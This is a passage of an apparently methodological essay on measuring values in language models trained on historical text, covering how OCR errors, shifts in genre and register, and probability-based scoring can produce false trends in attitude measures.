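Scholars in the digital humanities have mostly studied the other case, in which the tool is sound and the text is damaged. *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis* (Hill and Hengchen, 2019) used Eighteenth Century Collections Online (ECCO), a commercial archive of about 200,000 scanned volumes. Typists had separately keyed in 2,231 of its works, so Hill and Hengchen could compare the scanned and typed versions of some 337,000 pages.

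On an average page, 74 per cent of the words in the OCR text matched the typed text, and the OCR recovered 81 per cent of the typed words. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.77. The OCR version contained 2.7 million distinct word forms, compared with 0.77 million in the typed version, and most of the extra forms must be misreadings.

Hill and Hengchen then ran four common analyses on both versions: topic modelling, collocation (which words occur together), word vectors and authorship attribution. Van Strien, Beelen and colleagues summarise the results in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*. Most of the analyses worked well when OCR quality was above 80 per cent and very poorly when it was below 70 per cent. Between 70 and 80 per cent, the results depended on the task. The average ECCO page falls in this range. The Linguistic DNA project, which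 traces how concepts developed, had hoped to use the whole archive but settled for the typed subset, as its *Experimenting with the imperfect* (2016) explains.

In a 2020 study, van Strien and colleagues used about 30,000 newspaper articles with human corrections, many of them from the *Sydney Morning Herald* of 1842 to 1945. They sorted the articles into four bands of OCR quality and ran standard software on both the OCR text and the corrected text. The software was much worse at splitting the OCR text into sentences, even where the OCR was mostly correct, because one wrong character can create a false sentence break. The F-score for recognising the names of people fell from 0.87 in the best band to 0.63 in the worst, and for countries, cities and similar places it fell from 0.76 to 0.54. The real losses are probably larger, because the scores cover only words that the researchers could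 match between the two versions, and in the worst band they could match only 30 per cent.

Scanning errors affect topic models less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Embedding-based Topic Models to OCR Noise* (2024) summarises a study of eighteenth-century texts in which topics from OCR aligned well with those from clean text. KB Lab, the research arm of the Dutch national library, found that OCR did not generally harm topic modelling or document classification of Dutch newspapers, journals and books, and sometimes improved the results.

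Noise in the test text can still lower recent language models' scores. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that text-only models asked to find Latin passages scored more than 14 points lower on raw ECCO text than on corrected text. Translation can be robust to such errors, though. In *When Simpler Is Better* (2026), OCR got nearly a third of the characters in medieval Latin manuscripts wrong, yet giving GPT-4o a perfect transcription raised its translation score only from 26.0 to 27.9. Both scores are low, so the translation was probably hard for other reasons as well.

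Most of these results probably arise because identifying a topic or document class draws on many words, so a few misreadings hardly matter, while identifying a name or a sentence boundary depends on a few characters. Measures of values can depend on many words or on very few. OCR errors may leave it clear that an editorial is about temperance but destroy the one word that shows which side it takes. Even measures of style are at risk. *Effect of data quality on the automated identification of register features* found that worse OCR in ECCO disrupted the identification of most of the linguistic features that researchers use to tell registers apart.

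### Weaker attitudes and false trends

Suppose that 60 per cent of the passages on some practice contain a word of condemnation, 20 per cent contain a word of praise, and the rest contain neither. Net condemnation is then 40 points. If OCR destroys a quarter of the words of both kinds at random, the figures become 45 and 15 per cent, and net condemnation falls to 30 points. In general,

$$\text{measured}_d = r_d \times \text{true}_d$$

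where $d$ is a decade or a source and $r_d$ is the share of verdict words that survive there. Errors unrelated to content therefore pull the measure towards zero. A model trained on these passages gets fewer intact examples of either verdict, so one would expect it to look more neutral than its sources. It may recover part of the loss by learning from context that *sharneful* and *shameful* mean the same thing.

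The ratio of condemnation to praise in this example is 3 to 1 before and after the damage. This makes the ratio a safer measure than the difference, as long as OCR damages both kinds of word equally often.

Random errors can also create a trend when their rate changes over time. In the invented case below, attitudes stay constant for sixty years while the scans improve.

| Decade | True net condemnation | Verdict words that survive | Measured net condemnation |
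|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| 1880s | 40 | 85% | 34 |
| 1910s | 40 | 95% | 38 |

Condemnation appears to grow by ten points. Three models, each trained on one of these decades, could show the same false increase, and a larger training corpus would not correct it if the scans were equally bad throughout.

Error rates also vary with typeface. *A Benchmark of State-Space Models vs. Transformers and BiLSTM-based Models* (2026) reports that, on historical newspapers, most of the specially trained models had character error rates of 1.8 to 2.7 per cent for Antiqua, or roman type. On Fraktur, the German blackletter, the best of them had rates of about 3 per cent, while one model's rate rose to 6.2 per cent from 2.4 per cent on Antiqua. German publishers long preferred Fraktur for popular and religious works and roman type for much of science, so in German a difference between typefaces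 can look like a difference between genres, and therefore between opinions.

Errors in the Polish corpus show how damage can vary with the type of publication. Kocur counted words with visible damage, such as a digit joined to a letter or a capital in the middle of a word. The rate was 1.83 per cent in the scanned texts, which are mostly periodicals, and 0.26 per cent in the transcribed literary works. Since the literary works are clean, he treats their 0.26 per cent as false alarms and puts the true rate in the scanned texts at 1.57 per cent. At that rate, random damage would shrink a 40-point difference by less than one point. But his checks can't detect a misreading that produces another plausible word, so the real rate is higher.

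Cleaning can also skew a corpus. A project that discarded whole documents above some error rate would lose more newspapers than books if newspapers scanned worse, and that would shift the opinions in its corpus. Kocur found no document that was mostly noise, so his software removes only the damaged lines.

### When "suck" became an obscenity

Errors that turn one word into another can do much more harm than random damage. A well-known example comes from Google Books, whose Ngram Viewer charts how often a word occurs in scanned books from each year. Until about 1800, English printers used the long s (ſ) at the beginning and in the middle of words. It looks almost like an f, and OCR software often transcribed it as one. This turned *suck* into an obscenity, and a single manual on nursing infants could add dozens of false examples. As a result, the charts showed the swearword as common in the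 eighteenth century and then nearly disappearing.

The drop in the chart around 1800 reflects a change in typeface, though it could be misread as English writers becoming prudish. OCR errors also don't necessarily decline steadily with time. Hill and Hengchen found no statistical relationship between the date of an eighteenth-century text and the accuracy of its OCR. Errors tied to the long s stay roughly constant for as long as printers use the letter, then drop sharply when printers abandon it.

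The letter *s* was the only single letter that made OCR significantly less likely to read a word correctly. Joined letters such as *ct* and *ff* had the same effect. Hill and Hengchen estimate that 27 per cent of the words in the corpus were at risk of being misread for one of these reasons. The letter *f* appears in 11 per cent of the distinct word forms in the typed version and 34 per cent of those in the OCR version.

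They also compared the 500 most frequent words in each version, leaving out function words such as *the*. A fifth of the words were on only one of the two lists, including *soul*, *foul*, *justice*, *happiness* and *passion*, which someone studying values might want to count. *Fame* is the ninth most frequent word in the OCR version but is not in the top twenty of the typed one, presumably because the OCR often misread *same* as *fame*. Counting words in the OCR version would therefore exaggerate how often eighteenth-century writers mentioned fame.

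Even a low error rate on a common word can produce more false instances of a rare word than there are real ones. Suppose a corpus contains *soul* 1,000 times and *foul* 100 times, and OCR misreads a fifth of the instances of *soul* as *foul*. The transcription then has 300 instances of *foul*, and two-thirds of them are false. A measure that treats *foul* as a sign of moral disgust would mostly be counting misread instances of *soul*, a religious word.

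Hill and Hengchen suggest changing *f* to *s* wherever the transcribed word does not exist. This would correct *rofe* to *rose*. It would not change *fame* or *foul*, because both are real words, so the misreadings most likely to distort a value measure would remain. A language model can partly compensate by learning that "immortal foul" is about the soul, but it would also learn to connect *foul* with heaven and salvation.

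The long s matters much less for some period models than for others. It had disappeared from ordinary English printing before 1831, when most of Talkie's text begins. TypewriterLM's corpus starts in 1700, so its oldest books could contain this scanning error.

### Fluent errors

Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder to spot. A vision-language model transcribes an image much as a chatbot writes an answer, relying on predictions of which word comes next. When the print is unclear, it tends to produce a plausible word instead of a string of symbols.

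In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, with TrOCR, a model built specifically for OCR. They fine-tuned both models on about 195,000 images of single lines, mostly from eighteenth-century books, and tested them on about 10,000 others. Qwen got 0.60 per cent of characters and 2.5 per cent of words wrong, while TrOCR got 1.05 per cent of characters and 3.9 per cent of words wrong.

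When TrOCR lost its place, it sometimes produced obvious nonsense, such as *hards* for *Lords*. Qwen's mistakes included "merely enforced" for "rigorously enforced", which is good English with nearly the opposite meaning. Qwen also modernised *Antient* to *Ancient* and *imploy* to *employ*, although it was trained on transcriptions that kept the old spelling.

The evidence for this contrast is mainly examples. A substantial share of both models' errors were real words, and the overall proportions did not clearly differ. The rates at which the models altered old forms did not clearly differ either, once Vesalainen and colleagues had accounted for the long s. TrOCR mostly split joined letters such as *æ*, while Qwen also replaced whole spellings. Vesalainen and colleagues think Qwen's much lower error rate may outweigh the risk even for careful editors, if they know what to look for.

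For the study of values, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Random errors weaken an attitude expressed in the text, but a system that replaces doubtful words with likely ones could push the text towards the opinions in its modern training data. There are too few published examples to show whether this happens with opinions, but Levine and colleagues found that vision-language systems inserted modern facts into their corpus, which is a serious problem for a model that must know nothing after 1930. They are now developing their own OCR system for old text.

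Scanning errors can also make a text look older than it is. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,029 pages from Russian books printed between 1752 and 1801. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.4 per cent of all characters wrong, but 9.8 per cent of the letters specific to the period. Several models inserted medieval Slavonic letters that Peter the Great's reforms had removed from the type used in such books. GPT-4o did so in 59 per cent of files, while Claude 3.7 and Qwen 2.5 rarely did.

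Levchenko attributes this to how the models were trained. They were trained on Russian from many periods without clear labels, so any archaic letter came to signal "old text" in general. She also found that the type of error varied with the book's subject, which could mislead a later study of attitudes. If software inserts more archaic letters into religious books than into scientific ones, a model trained on the transcriptions can learn a link between spelling and religion that isn't in the printed books.

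FineBooks' *Historical-text OCR · IMPACT-BHL ground truth*, a 2026 leaderboard, shows that some models which transcribe full pages well invent fluent text on nearly empty ones. FineBooks, a project of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, plans to retranscribe public domain collections with leading models. Much future training text may come from such models, so their errors will matter more than those of the old scanners.

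Asking a language model to correct OCR has had mixed results. In Levchenko's tests, correction without the page image always made the transcription worse, because the models rewrote the text instead of making small repairs. In *Detecting Latin in Historical Books*, correction by OpenAI's o1 made ECCO text usable again. These findings are compatible because ECCO's raw text was very poor and the researchers only needed to recognise Latin, whereas Levchenko required every letter to match the page. Correction can make a text easier to analyse but less faithful to the original. A study of attitudes needs a faithful text, at least for the words that express a judgement.

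### What an evaluator should record

The evaluator needs a separate error rate for each combination of decade and source, such as newspapers of the 1880s, because differences between these rates create false trends, and an average for the whole corpus doesn't show them. The most reliable way to measure the rates is to draw random pages from each group, transcribe them by hand and compare the transcriptions with the scanned text.

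Where hand transcription is impractical, there are quicker ways to estimate OCR quality. Van Strien and colleagues found that the share of words in a dictionary tracks it fairly well. But this measure misses errors that are themselves dictionary words, such as *foul* and *merely*, and a system that silently modernises spelling will score better than one that copies the page. The OCR software's own confidence scores also tracked accuracy in Hill and Hengchen's data, though they were too high.

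The record should also include the name and version of the transcription. *Quantifying the Impact of the ECCO Remediation Project* (Houghton, 2023) reports that Gale, ECCO's publisher, replaced the archive's OCR text in May 2023. Hill and Hengchen's figures therefore describe the older text. Error rates also depend on whether a modernised letter counts as a mistake. FineBooks reports one score with the long s kept and another with it changed to an ordinary s. In *When Simpler Is Better*, the OCR engine with the lowest character error rate did not give the best translations, partly because some of another engine's changes counted as errors but helped the translator.

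The most useful figure is the error rate on the words that the value measure uses. To estimate it, an evaluator can check 200 occurrences of *foul* in the OCR text against the page images and count how many are genuine. If a tenth are false, the estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points. This check misses cases where OCR turned *foul* into something else, so the evaluator also has to compare hand-transcribed pages with the OCR text to find the words that were lost.

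Words of praise and blame need separate OCR accuracy rates, because their letters differ. In eighteenth-century type, *shameful* begins with a long s, while *honourable* has no s at all. If OCR preserves 70 per cent of the uses of *shameful* and 90 per cent of the uses of *honourable*, praise will appear more common than blame, by nine to seven, in a corpus that uses the two words equally often.

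## Can a difference in genre or formality look like a difference in values?

Even with perfect scans and uniform spelling, a model would learn more from some kinds of writing than from others. A preacher and a shipping reporter writing in the same week of 1880 may have the same convictions, but only the preacher has much occasion to express them. A model trained mainly on sermons will therefore seem more severe than one trained mainly on shipping news, whatever the writers believed.

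The two texts differ in register. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, distinguish register from style, the language habits of a person or group. The features of a register serve a function in the situation where it is used. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, list purpose, audience, mode and the circumstances of production among the factors that define a register. For example, *I* and *you* are common in private letters because the writer and the reader know each other.

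### Measuring register by counting

In the 1980s, the linguist Douglas Biber developed a way to measure register. His programs counted 67 features, such as nouns, passives and contractions, in 481 spoken and written texts of modern British English from 23 genres. He then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to find groups of features that rise and fall together. Biber assumed that features occur together because they serve a common purpose, and he named each group, or dimension, after the purpose he saw in it. The names are therefore interpretations of counts that are themselves fairly mechanical.

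Biber and Finegan (1989), in *Drift and the Evolution of English Style*, use three of these dimensions. Dimension A runs from involved to informational language. Nouns, prepositions and long words raise a text's score, while contractions, *I*, *you*, emphatic words and verbs of thought and feeling lower it. Dimension B measures how explicitly a text identifies what it refers to. Relative clauses raise the score, and words like *there* and *soon*, which depend on the situation, lower it. Dimension C measures abstractness, mostly through passives. The score on each dimension is

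$$\text{score}=\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{raising}} z_f-\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{lowering}} z_f$$

where $z_f$ is the rate of feature $f$ per 1,000 words, standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On dimension A, modern academic prose scores about 15, personal letters about −20 and face-to-face conversation about −35.

Value measures also respond to many involved features. Someone who writes "I think it simply dreadful" in a letter might write "the practice is attended with serious injury" in a report. The opinion is the same, but a probe or a judge could easily score the letter as the stronger condemnation.

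### How English prose changed

Biber and Finegan scored 115 essays, works of fiction and letters from the seventeenth century to about 1950.

| Dimension and genre | 17th century | 18th century | 19th century, to 1865 | 1865 to about 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (informational), essays | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| A, fiction | −1.0 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| A, letters | −7.2 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
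| B (explicit reference), essays | 6.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| B, fiction | 5.4 | 9.6 | 5.3 | −1.1 |
| B, letters | −1.0 | 3.3 | 1.2 | −3.4 |

They call the overall pattern a drift towards more oral styles, though prose moved away from speech in the eighteenth century before moving back later. Fiction is an exception on dimension A, where the modern texts are more informational than the seventeenth-century ones. But all the seventeenth-century fiction comes from two writers, Aphra Behn and John Bunyan.

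Nineteenth-century essays and letters are 12.7 points apart on dimension A. Between any two periods, the average for essays differs by at most 6.3 points and the average for letters by at most 8.9. Switching from letters to essays therefore changes the score more than three centuries of change within either genre did. The sample is small, at about 120,000 words mostly by male literary authors, and the changes in essays on dimension A are not statistically significant. The gap between the genres is probably real, because it is much larger than these changes.

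Academic writing became more compressed rather than more colloquial, packing information into noun phrases instead of clauses, according to Biber and Gray (2013) in *Being Specific about Historical Change*. *The historical evolution of phrasal discourse styles in academic writing* finds that no register of the eighteenth or early nineteenth century used this phrasal style. "Formal" therefore meant something different in 1830. An evaluator who asks a modern model to make a question more formal may get a string of nouns that is as unlike a period model's training text as slang would be.

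### How a changing mix imitates a change of mind

If a measure averages over genres, its value in decade $d$ is

$$A_d=\sum_g w_{g,d}\,a_{g,d}$$

where $w_{g,d}$ is the share of genre $g$ in the corpus and $a_{g,d}$ is the attitude expressed in that genre. The change between two decades splits exactly into two terms:

$$\Delta A=\sum_g \Delta w_g\,\bar a_g+\sum_g \bar w_g\,\Delta a_g$$

The bars stand for averages over the two decades. The left-hand sum measures the effect of the changing mix of genres, and the right-hand sum measures the effect of changes in attitude within genres.

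In an invented corpus, 60 per cent of sermon passages on gambling condemn it, compared with 20 per cent of newspaper passages, and these rates stay constant over time. If sermons shrink from half of the corpus to a tenth, overall condemnation falls from 40 to 24 per cent. The change in genre mix accounts for the entire drop (−0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = −16), and preachers and journalists are no more tolerant of gambling than before.

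Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, found this problem in the Google Books corpus, which many researchers had used to track culture. Scientific texts made up a growing share of it throughout the twentieth century. One sign of this is that capitalized *Figure*, as used in captions, became more common than *figure* in the 1960s.

To find the words responsible for the difference between two decades, Pechenick and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

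$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\bigl(H(P)+H(Q)\bigr)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the word frequencies of the two decades, and $H$ is entropy, the average surprise per word in bits. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no words in common. It is a sum over individual words, so one can rank words by how much they contribute. Between the 1930s and the 1940s, *Hitler* and words about war stand out, as expected. But rising mentions of years also contribute heavily, and academic citations are full of years. Someone studying attitudes to the past could mistake this rise for a growing interest in history.

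"Characterizing the Google Books Corpus" reports that, of the English data sets it examined, only the second version of the fiction collection was not heavily influenced by professional texts. It concludes that this calls into question the vast majority of existing claims drawn from Google Books.

*The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) reports that 71 per cent of the changes from one linguistic norm to another in its American data happened before 1900, and that later changes behaved no differently. This is good evidence that the surge in scientific writing that began around 1900 does not explain its results, but it doesn't rule out an effect from earlier shifts between genres. The dates also matter for period models, because the surge mostly came after TypewriterLM's text but overlaps with the last three decades of Talkie's.

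Even within a narrow category such as news, a change in the mix of sources can look like a change in how people write. Biber and Gray combined British and American newspaper reports with 1,000 news articles from *Time* magazine, which entered their data in 1925. Clauses like "warned the Tsar that…" appeared to fall sharply between 1875 and 1925. When they plotted the sources separately, the fall disappeared, because *Time* used fewer such clauses. Writers use these clauses to report what other people say and think, so someone reading the combined data could have concluded that journalists had stopped quoting opinions.

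Linguists have disagreed about whether modal verbs, such as *must* and *should*, are in decline. Geoffrey Leech found a decline in samples balanced across genres. Neil Millar found that some modals were increasing in *Time* magazine, and Leech then found the decline again in a larger mixed corpus. These verbs express obligation, among other things, so a researcher who treated them as a sign of moral strictness could have reached opposite conclusions from the two kinds of corpus.

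A change in the mix of genres can reflect a real cultural change. If publishers printed fewer sermons because fewer people wanted them, the culture changed, though this doesn't show that preachers softened. But the mix could also change because a library stopped buying sermons, and word counts can't distinguish the two cases. Google Books also contains roughly one copy of each book, however many people read it. The name *Frodo* appears in its fiction in the mid-1950s and then declines, but this doesn't show how many people were reading Tolkien.

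### Attitudes from word vectors, and the shuffled control

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, measured attitudes with word vectors, lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They used a separate set of vectors for each decade of American text. For an occupation with vector $o$, the measure is essentially

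$$\text{bias}(o)=\lVert o-v_{\text{men}}\rVert-\lVert o-v_{\text{women}}\rVert$$

where $v_{\text{men}}$ and $v_{\text{women}}$ average the vectors of words such as *he* and *she*. A positive value means that the occupation is closer to the words for women.

The measure tracked women's share of occupations in census figures over the twentieth century, which is good evidence that the vectors reflect something outside the text. But the census records who did a job, and writers would put *nurse* near *she* if most nurses were women, whether or not the writers approved. The census cannot validate the ethnic stereotypes in the same way, because there is no official count of how people regarded Asian Americans.

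The compilers of the Corpus of Historical American English tried to keep its broad genres balanced from decade to decade, which gives it an advantage over Google Books. But Biber and Gray point out that compilers of corpora this size pay less attention to the more specific kinds of writing within each broad genre.

Word vectors can also shift without any change in meaning. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested three proposed laws of semantic change: frequent words change meaning more slowly, words with many senses change faster, and words typical of their category change less. They repeated the analyses on text shuffled across decades, so that each artificial decade was a random mixture of periods and no real change could remain.

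A real law of meaning change should disappear when the data are shuffled. The frequency effect largely remained, so it was mostly a product of the method. A rare word's vector is based on few examples, so it differs between any two samples, and this looks like a change in meaning. The effect of multiple senses was largely a by-product of frequency, and the effect of typicality was much weaker than earlier work had claimed.

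This result does not refute Garg and colleagues' findings. The laws concern how far a word moves, whereas the bias score compares two distances within one decade. Some of the error in an occupation's vector affects both distances and cancels, but the cancellation is imperfect if *he* and *she* differ in frequency and that difference changes over time. A shuffled control would show how large a trend the remaining error can produce.

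Shuffling texts across decades would not detect a genre effect, because it evens out the genres along with the attitudes. A trend caused by a changing mix of genres would disappear just as a real change in attitudes would. A better control is to shuffle dates only within each genre, so that sermons swap dates with sermons and newspapers with newspapers. Each artificial decade then keeps its actual mix of genres, but attitudes within each genre become the same across decades, so any trend that remains beyond noise comes from the mix.

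The same control would work for language models, but it requires training new ones. Training can be cheap, since Kocur trained his smallest Polish model for about 13 dollars. Reliable genre labels are probably harder to get.

### The genres in period models

Books from Harvard's library and the British Library make up 99.4 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text. In the corpus of Luo and colleagues, parliamentary debates make up 0.36 per cent, court proceedings 0.07 per cent and a collection of dialogues less than 0.01 per cent. The sources include no newspaper archive. The model's apparent opinions will therefore tend to be those that people put into books and that the two libraries kept.

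Instruction tuning adds its own registers. Luo and colleagues tuned one version of their model on about a thousand single answers and 30 longer conversations. Half of the conversations come from works such as catechisms and literary dialogues, and half from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the original speeches as the model's answers. A catechism answers questions with settled doctrine, and a parliamentary speaker defends a position. If the tuned model sounds more certain than the base model, these ways of answering may be the cause.

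In the Polish corpus, by contrast, periodical issues make up 94.2 per cent of the scanned documents, and 78.6 per cent of all the text comes from the digital library of one university in Kraków. Most of the scanned documents appeared in Austria-Hungary. An evaluator who compared the Polish models with TypewriterLM would be comparing newspapers with books as well as Poles with English speakers.

Kocur's data also show that spelling can depend strongly on the newspaper. In Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used the spelling *-cja* in 5 per cent of the relevant words, while *Dziennik Polski* used it in 98 per cent. If newspapers with different house spellings also took different political lines, spelling could therefore correlate with opinion even within one city.

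### How a prompt selects a register

A model trained on many registers does not have to average them every time it writes. The opening words make some registers more likely than others, and the continuation follows accordingly:

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_r P(r\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{hostile}\mid r,\text{prompt})$$

This is the same weighted average as before, except that the prompt now influences the weights. A prompt that sounds like the start of an editorial gives a large weight to editorials and to the attitudes they usually expressed.

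Kocur's spelling tests show that a prompt can change which spelling a model uses. After neutral prompts, his largest model wrote *-cja* in 27 per cent of the relevant words, close to the 33 per cent in comparable unseen text. After four newspaper passages that used only the older *-cya*, the figure dropped to 3 per cent. Whether the model's opinions change with its spelling remains untested.

His samples of generated text are more vivid but harder to interpret. He gave two models the period headline "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model wrote a denunciation with a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model wrote something like a demographic survey with invented and contradictory numbers, such as 700,000 foreign Jews in a province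 that supposedly once had 82,000 Jews in all. When the prompt was "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice, followed by an art exhibition and a millers' rally.

These outputs don't show that the larger model is less antisemitic. Kocur drew only one sample from each model, and another draw might have reversed the registers. The survey isn't neutral, since the headline already presents a group of people as a problem. The birth notice isn't evidence of tolerance, because births give a writer little occasion for prejudice. The two prompts differ in both topic and register, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

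Kocur also ran a larger test with 2,577 neutral prompts, taken from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. The larger model named such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4 per cent). He read 32 of those 320 and judged 3 to be prejudiced. That would suggest that roughly 1 per cent of all continuations are prejudiced, but an estimate based on three cases is very uncertain.

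The 1 per cent figure and the response to the headline each show how the model behaves after a particular kind of opening, so neither is its true level of prejudice. To isolate the effect of register, an evaluator could keep the topic fixed and write openings for an editorial, a statistical report, a sermon and a private letter, then draw several hundred continuations of each. If hostility varied more between registers than between models, comparing models on one opening would be of little use.

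The evaluator should also check that the model writes in the intended register. Nieth and colleagues gave seven modern models descriptions of a situation, such as a creative writing forum, and used Biber's 67 linguistic features to compare their output with human texts. The models deviated from the human texts in every setup, and size did not determine which model came closest. The evaluator could count the same features in a period model's answers.

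### A controlled test with Québec French

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained nine language models further on Québec French, varying the register but using 30 million tokens each time. The formal text came from literature, Wikipedia and news, and the informal text from forums, social media and transcribed speech. Research on period models lacks this kind of experiment.

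Across the nine models, scores on a Québec grammar test moved by at most 2 points. Register had a much larger effect on scores for understanding Québec expressions, which were 5.3 points higher on average after training on formal text than on informal text. Training on informal text lowered these scores in eight of the nine models but raised scores for understanding standard French expressions in all nine. Khan and colleagues examined one model, CroissantLLM, in more detail.

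| Further training of CroissantLLM | Québec grammar | Québec expressions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 27.5 |
| Formal text only | 89.9 | 35.7 |
| Half formal, half informal | 90.2 | 33.7 |
| Informal text only | 88.5 | 28.2 |
| Half and half, twice the tokens | 90.7 | 33.8 |
| All sources | 90.2 | 33.7 |
| All sources except literature | 90.3 | 28.3 |
| All sources except Wikipedia | 90.1 | 33.8 |

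Doubling the amount of text made almost no difference. Leaving out literature removed most of the gain, while leaving out Wikipedia, a larger and equally formal source, removed none. Khan and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to literary text rather than to formality. If a single genre can account for most of the result, "formal" and "informal" are too coarse to describe a training corpus.

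The experiment tested comprehension, not values, and used modern models that already knew French. Its closest test to one of attitudes was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. CroissantLLM's score rose from 50.4 to 56.6 with formal text and to 60.0 with informal text, but barely changed with an even mixture. When Khan and colleagues removed forums and social media from the full mix, the score rose from 53.1 to 65.0. They suggest that informal text interferes with judging sentiment, but that is hard to reconcile with the score of 60.0 from informal text alone. A safer reading is that genre can shift such a score by ten points or more in ways nobody can yet predict.

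Still, the design would work well for period models. Researchers could train separate models on sermons, newspapers and novels, using equal amounts of text from the same decade, and give them all the same attitude questions. Because the date is fixed, differences in their answers would show how much genre alone can contribute, including the opinions that come with each genre.

### The dispute over Talkie's sources

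Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) blame the corpus in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, the critique behind the Hungarian headline about Talkie. They argue that Talkie's makers used printed English text because it was easy to obtain, and that white, male and elite writers probably dominate it. Handwritten and multilingual sources are apparently missing. Their main example is a screenshot in which Talkie refuses to let a Black professor teach its child and recommends racial separation. They fear that casual users will assume everyone in 1930 thought this way.

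A model's bigoted answer cannot represent the views of a whole society. It is also only weak evidence that the choice of sources produced the bigotry, since a single reply cannot separate the effects of the writers, the genres, the conversational tuning and the wording of the question. Adding private letters to the training text would include people who never published, but letters also tend to use a more involved register, which could make attitudes of every kind sound stronger.

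Polay and colleagues concede that the sources needed for anything like the full archive do not exist in machine-readable form. So Talkie's makers could not simply have chosen a representative corpus, but they could have said more about the gaps. Five months before the release, Farr had raised questions with two of them, Levine and Radford, about what the corpus would include and leave out.

The disagreement is sharpest over whether to correct the model's answers afterwards. Talkie's makers described that as putting their thumb on the scale, and Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of data had already biased the model. The critics have the better argument, because no way of weighting the genres in a corpus is neutral. They also ask the team to release the training data. Talkie's makers have named the kinds of text they used but not the share of each, so outsiders cannot work out how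 much of a difference between Talkie and TypewriterLM comes from the mix.

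## When a test scores answers by their probability, does it measure content or style?

Knowing the mix of genres in a corpus helps an evaluator interpret a model's opinions, but the evaluator first has to extract them. This is awkward with base models, which may continue a question instead of answering it. Scoring answers by their probability avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything.

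The evaluator writes a question $q$ and several candidate answers, and attaches each candidate to the question in turn. The model gives every token of the candidate a probability, and the evaluator adds up the logarithms:

$$\ell(a\mid q)=\sum_{j}\log_2 P(a_j\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

The question's tokens provide context but don't count towards the total. The test treats the candidate with the highest total as the model's view. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, describes this as the procedure a standard testing tool applies to every multiple-choice task.

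Suppose the question is whether a married woman should take paid work, and the candidate answers are "No, for it is unbecoming in a wife" and "Yes, she deserves a career of her own". A period model may well give the first answer a higher probability. This could be because writers of the period disapproved of such work, or because even those who approved would not have worded their view like the second answer.

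### Why long answers favour style

Suppose the model's training text makes one verdict more likely by $c$ bits, but the candidate that gives this verdict is in an unfamiliar style, which costs $s$ bits per token. If both candidates have $n$ tokens, the difference between their scores is

$$\Delta\ell = c - ns$$

With $c=3$ and $s=0.5$, the verdict decides the result in answers of up to five tokens, and style decides it in answers of seven or more. At 40 tokens, style contributes 20 bits and the verdict only 3. The style penalty per token probably falls as an answer goes on, because the model can use the opening words to predict the style of the rest. But a verdict usually takes only a word or two, however long the answer is.

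Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, make a similar argument about grammar. They treat a sentence's probability as the probability that someone would express its message, multiplied by the probability that they would word it that way. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because people rarely mention several moons. Hu and colleagues conclude that comparing probabilities tests a model's knowledge of grammar only when the two sentences carry nearly the same message, and their predictions held in tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Testing a model's values instead requires pairs with the same form and different messages. The forms can never match exactly, because a different message needs at least one different word.

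The words that models predict to fill a gap in a sentence can show the effect of style. In *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?*, Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov gave three models 60 sentences with a word left out and compared their predictions. The models were the ordinary modern BERT, MacBERTh, which Manjavacas and Fonteyn trained from scratch on historical English, and BL Books, a modern model trained further on books from the nineteenth century onwards.

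In one test, the models filled the gap in "Have you come … to torment us before the time?" Of the total probability of each model's five most likely words, *hither* had 74 per cent in MacBERTh, while *here* had 92 per cent in BERT and 56 per cent in BL Books. The sentence closely follows a verse in Matthew's Gospel, where the King James Bible has *hither* and several modern translations have *here*. The models may simply have learned different translations with the same meaning.

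Another test sentence is about whether "known sexual …" should be given a platform. MacBERTh's five likeliest completions include *offenders*, *drunkards* and *delinquents*, while BERT's include *orientation*, *misconduct* and *minorities*. These lists differ in vocabulary, but the test doesn't show that they also differ in attitude. Someone looking for attitudes could easily read MacBERTh's words as the harsher judgement, even though the sentence already implies that the men have done something wrong. The sentence also uses a recent idiom, and BERT's likeliest completion, *orientation*, doesn't fit the grammar.

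### Chronologic's questions

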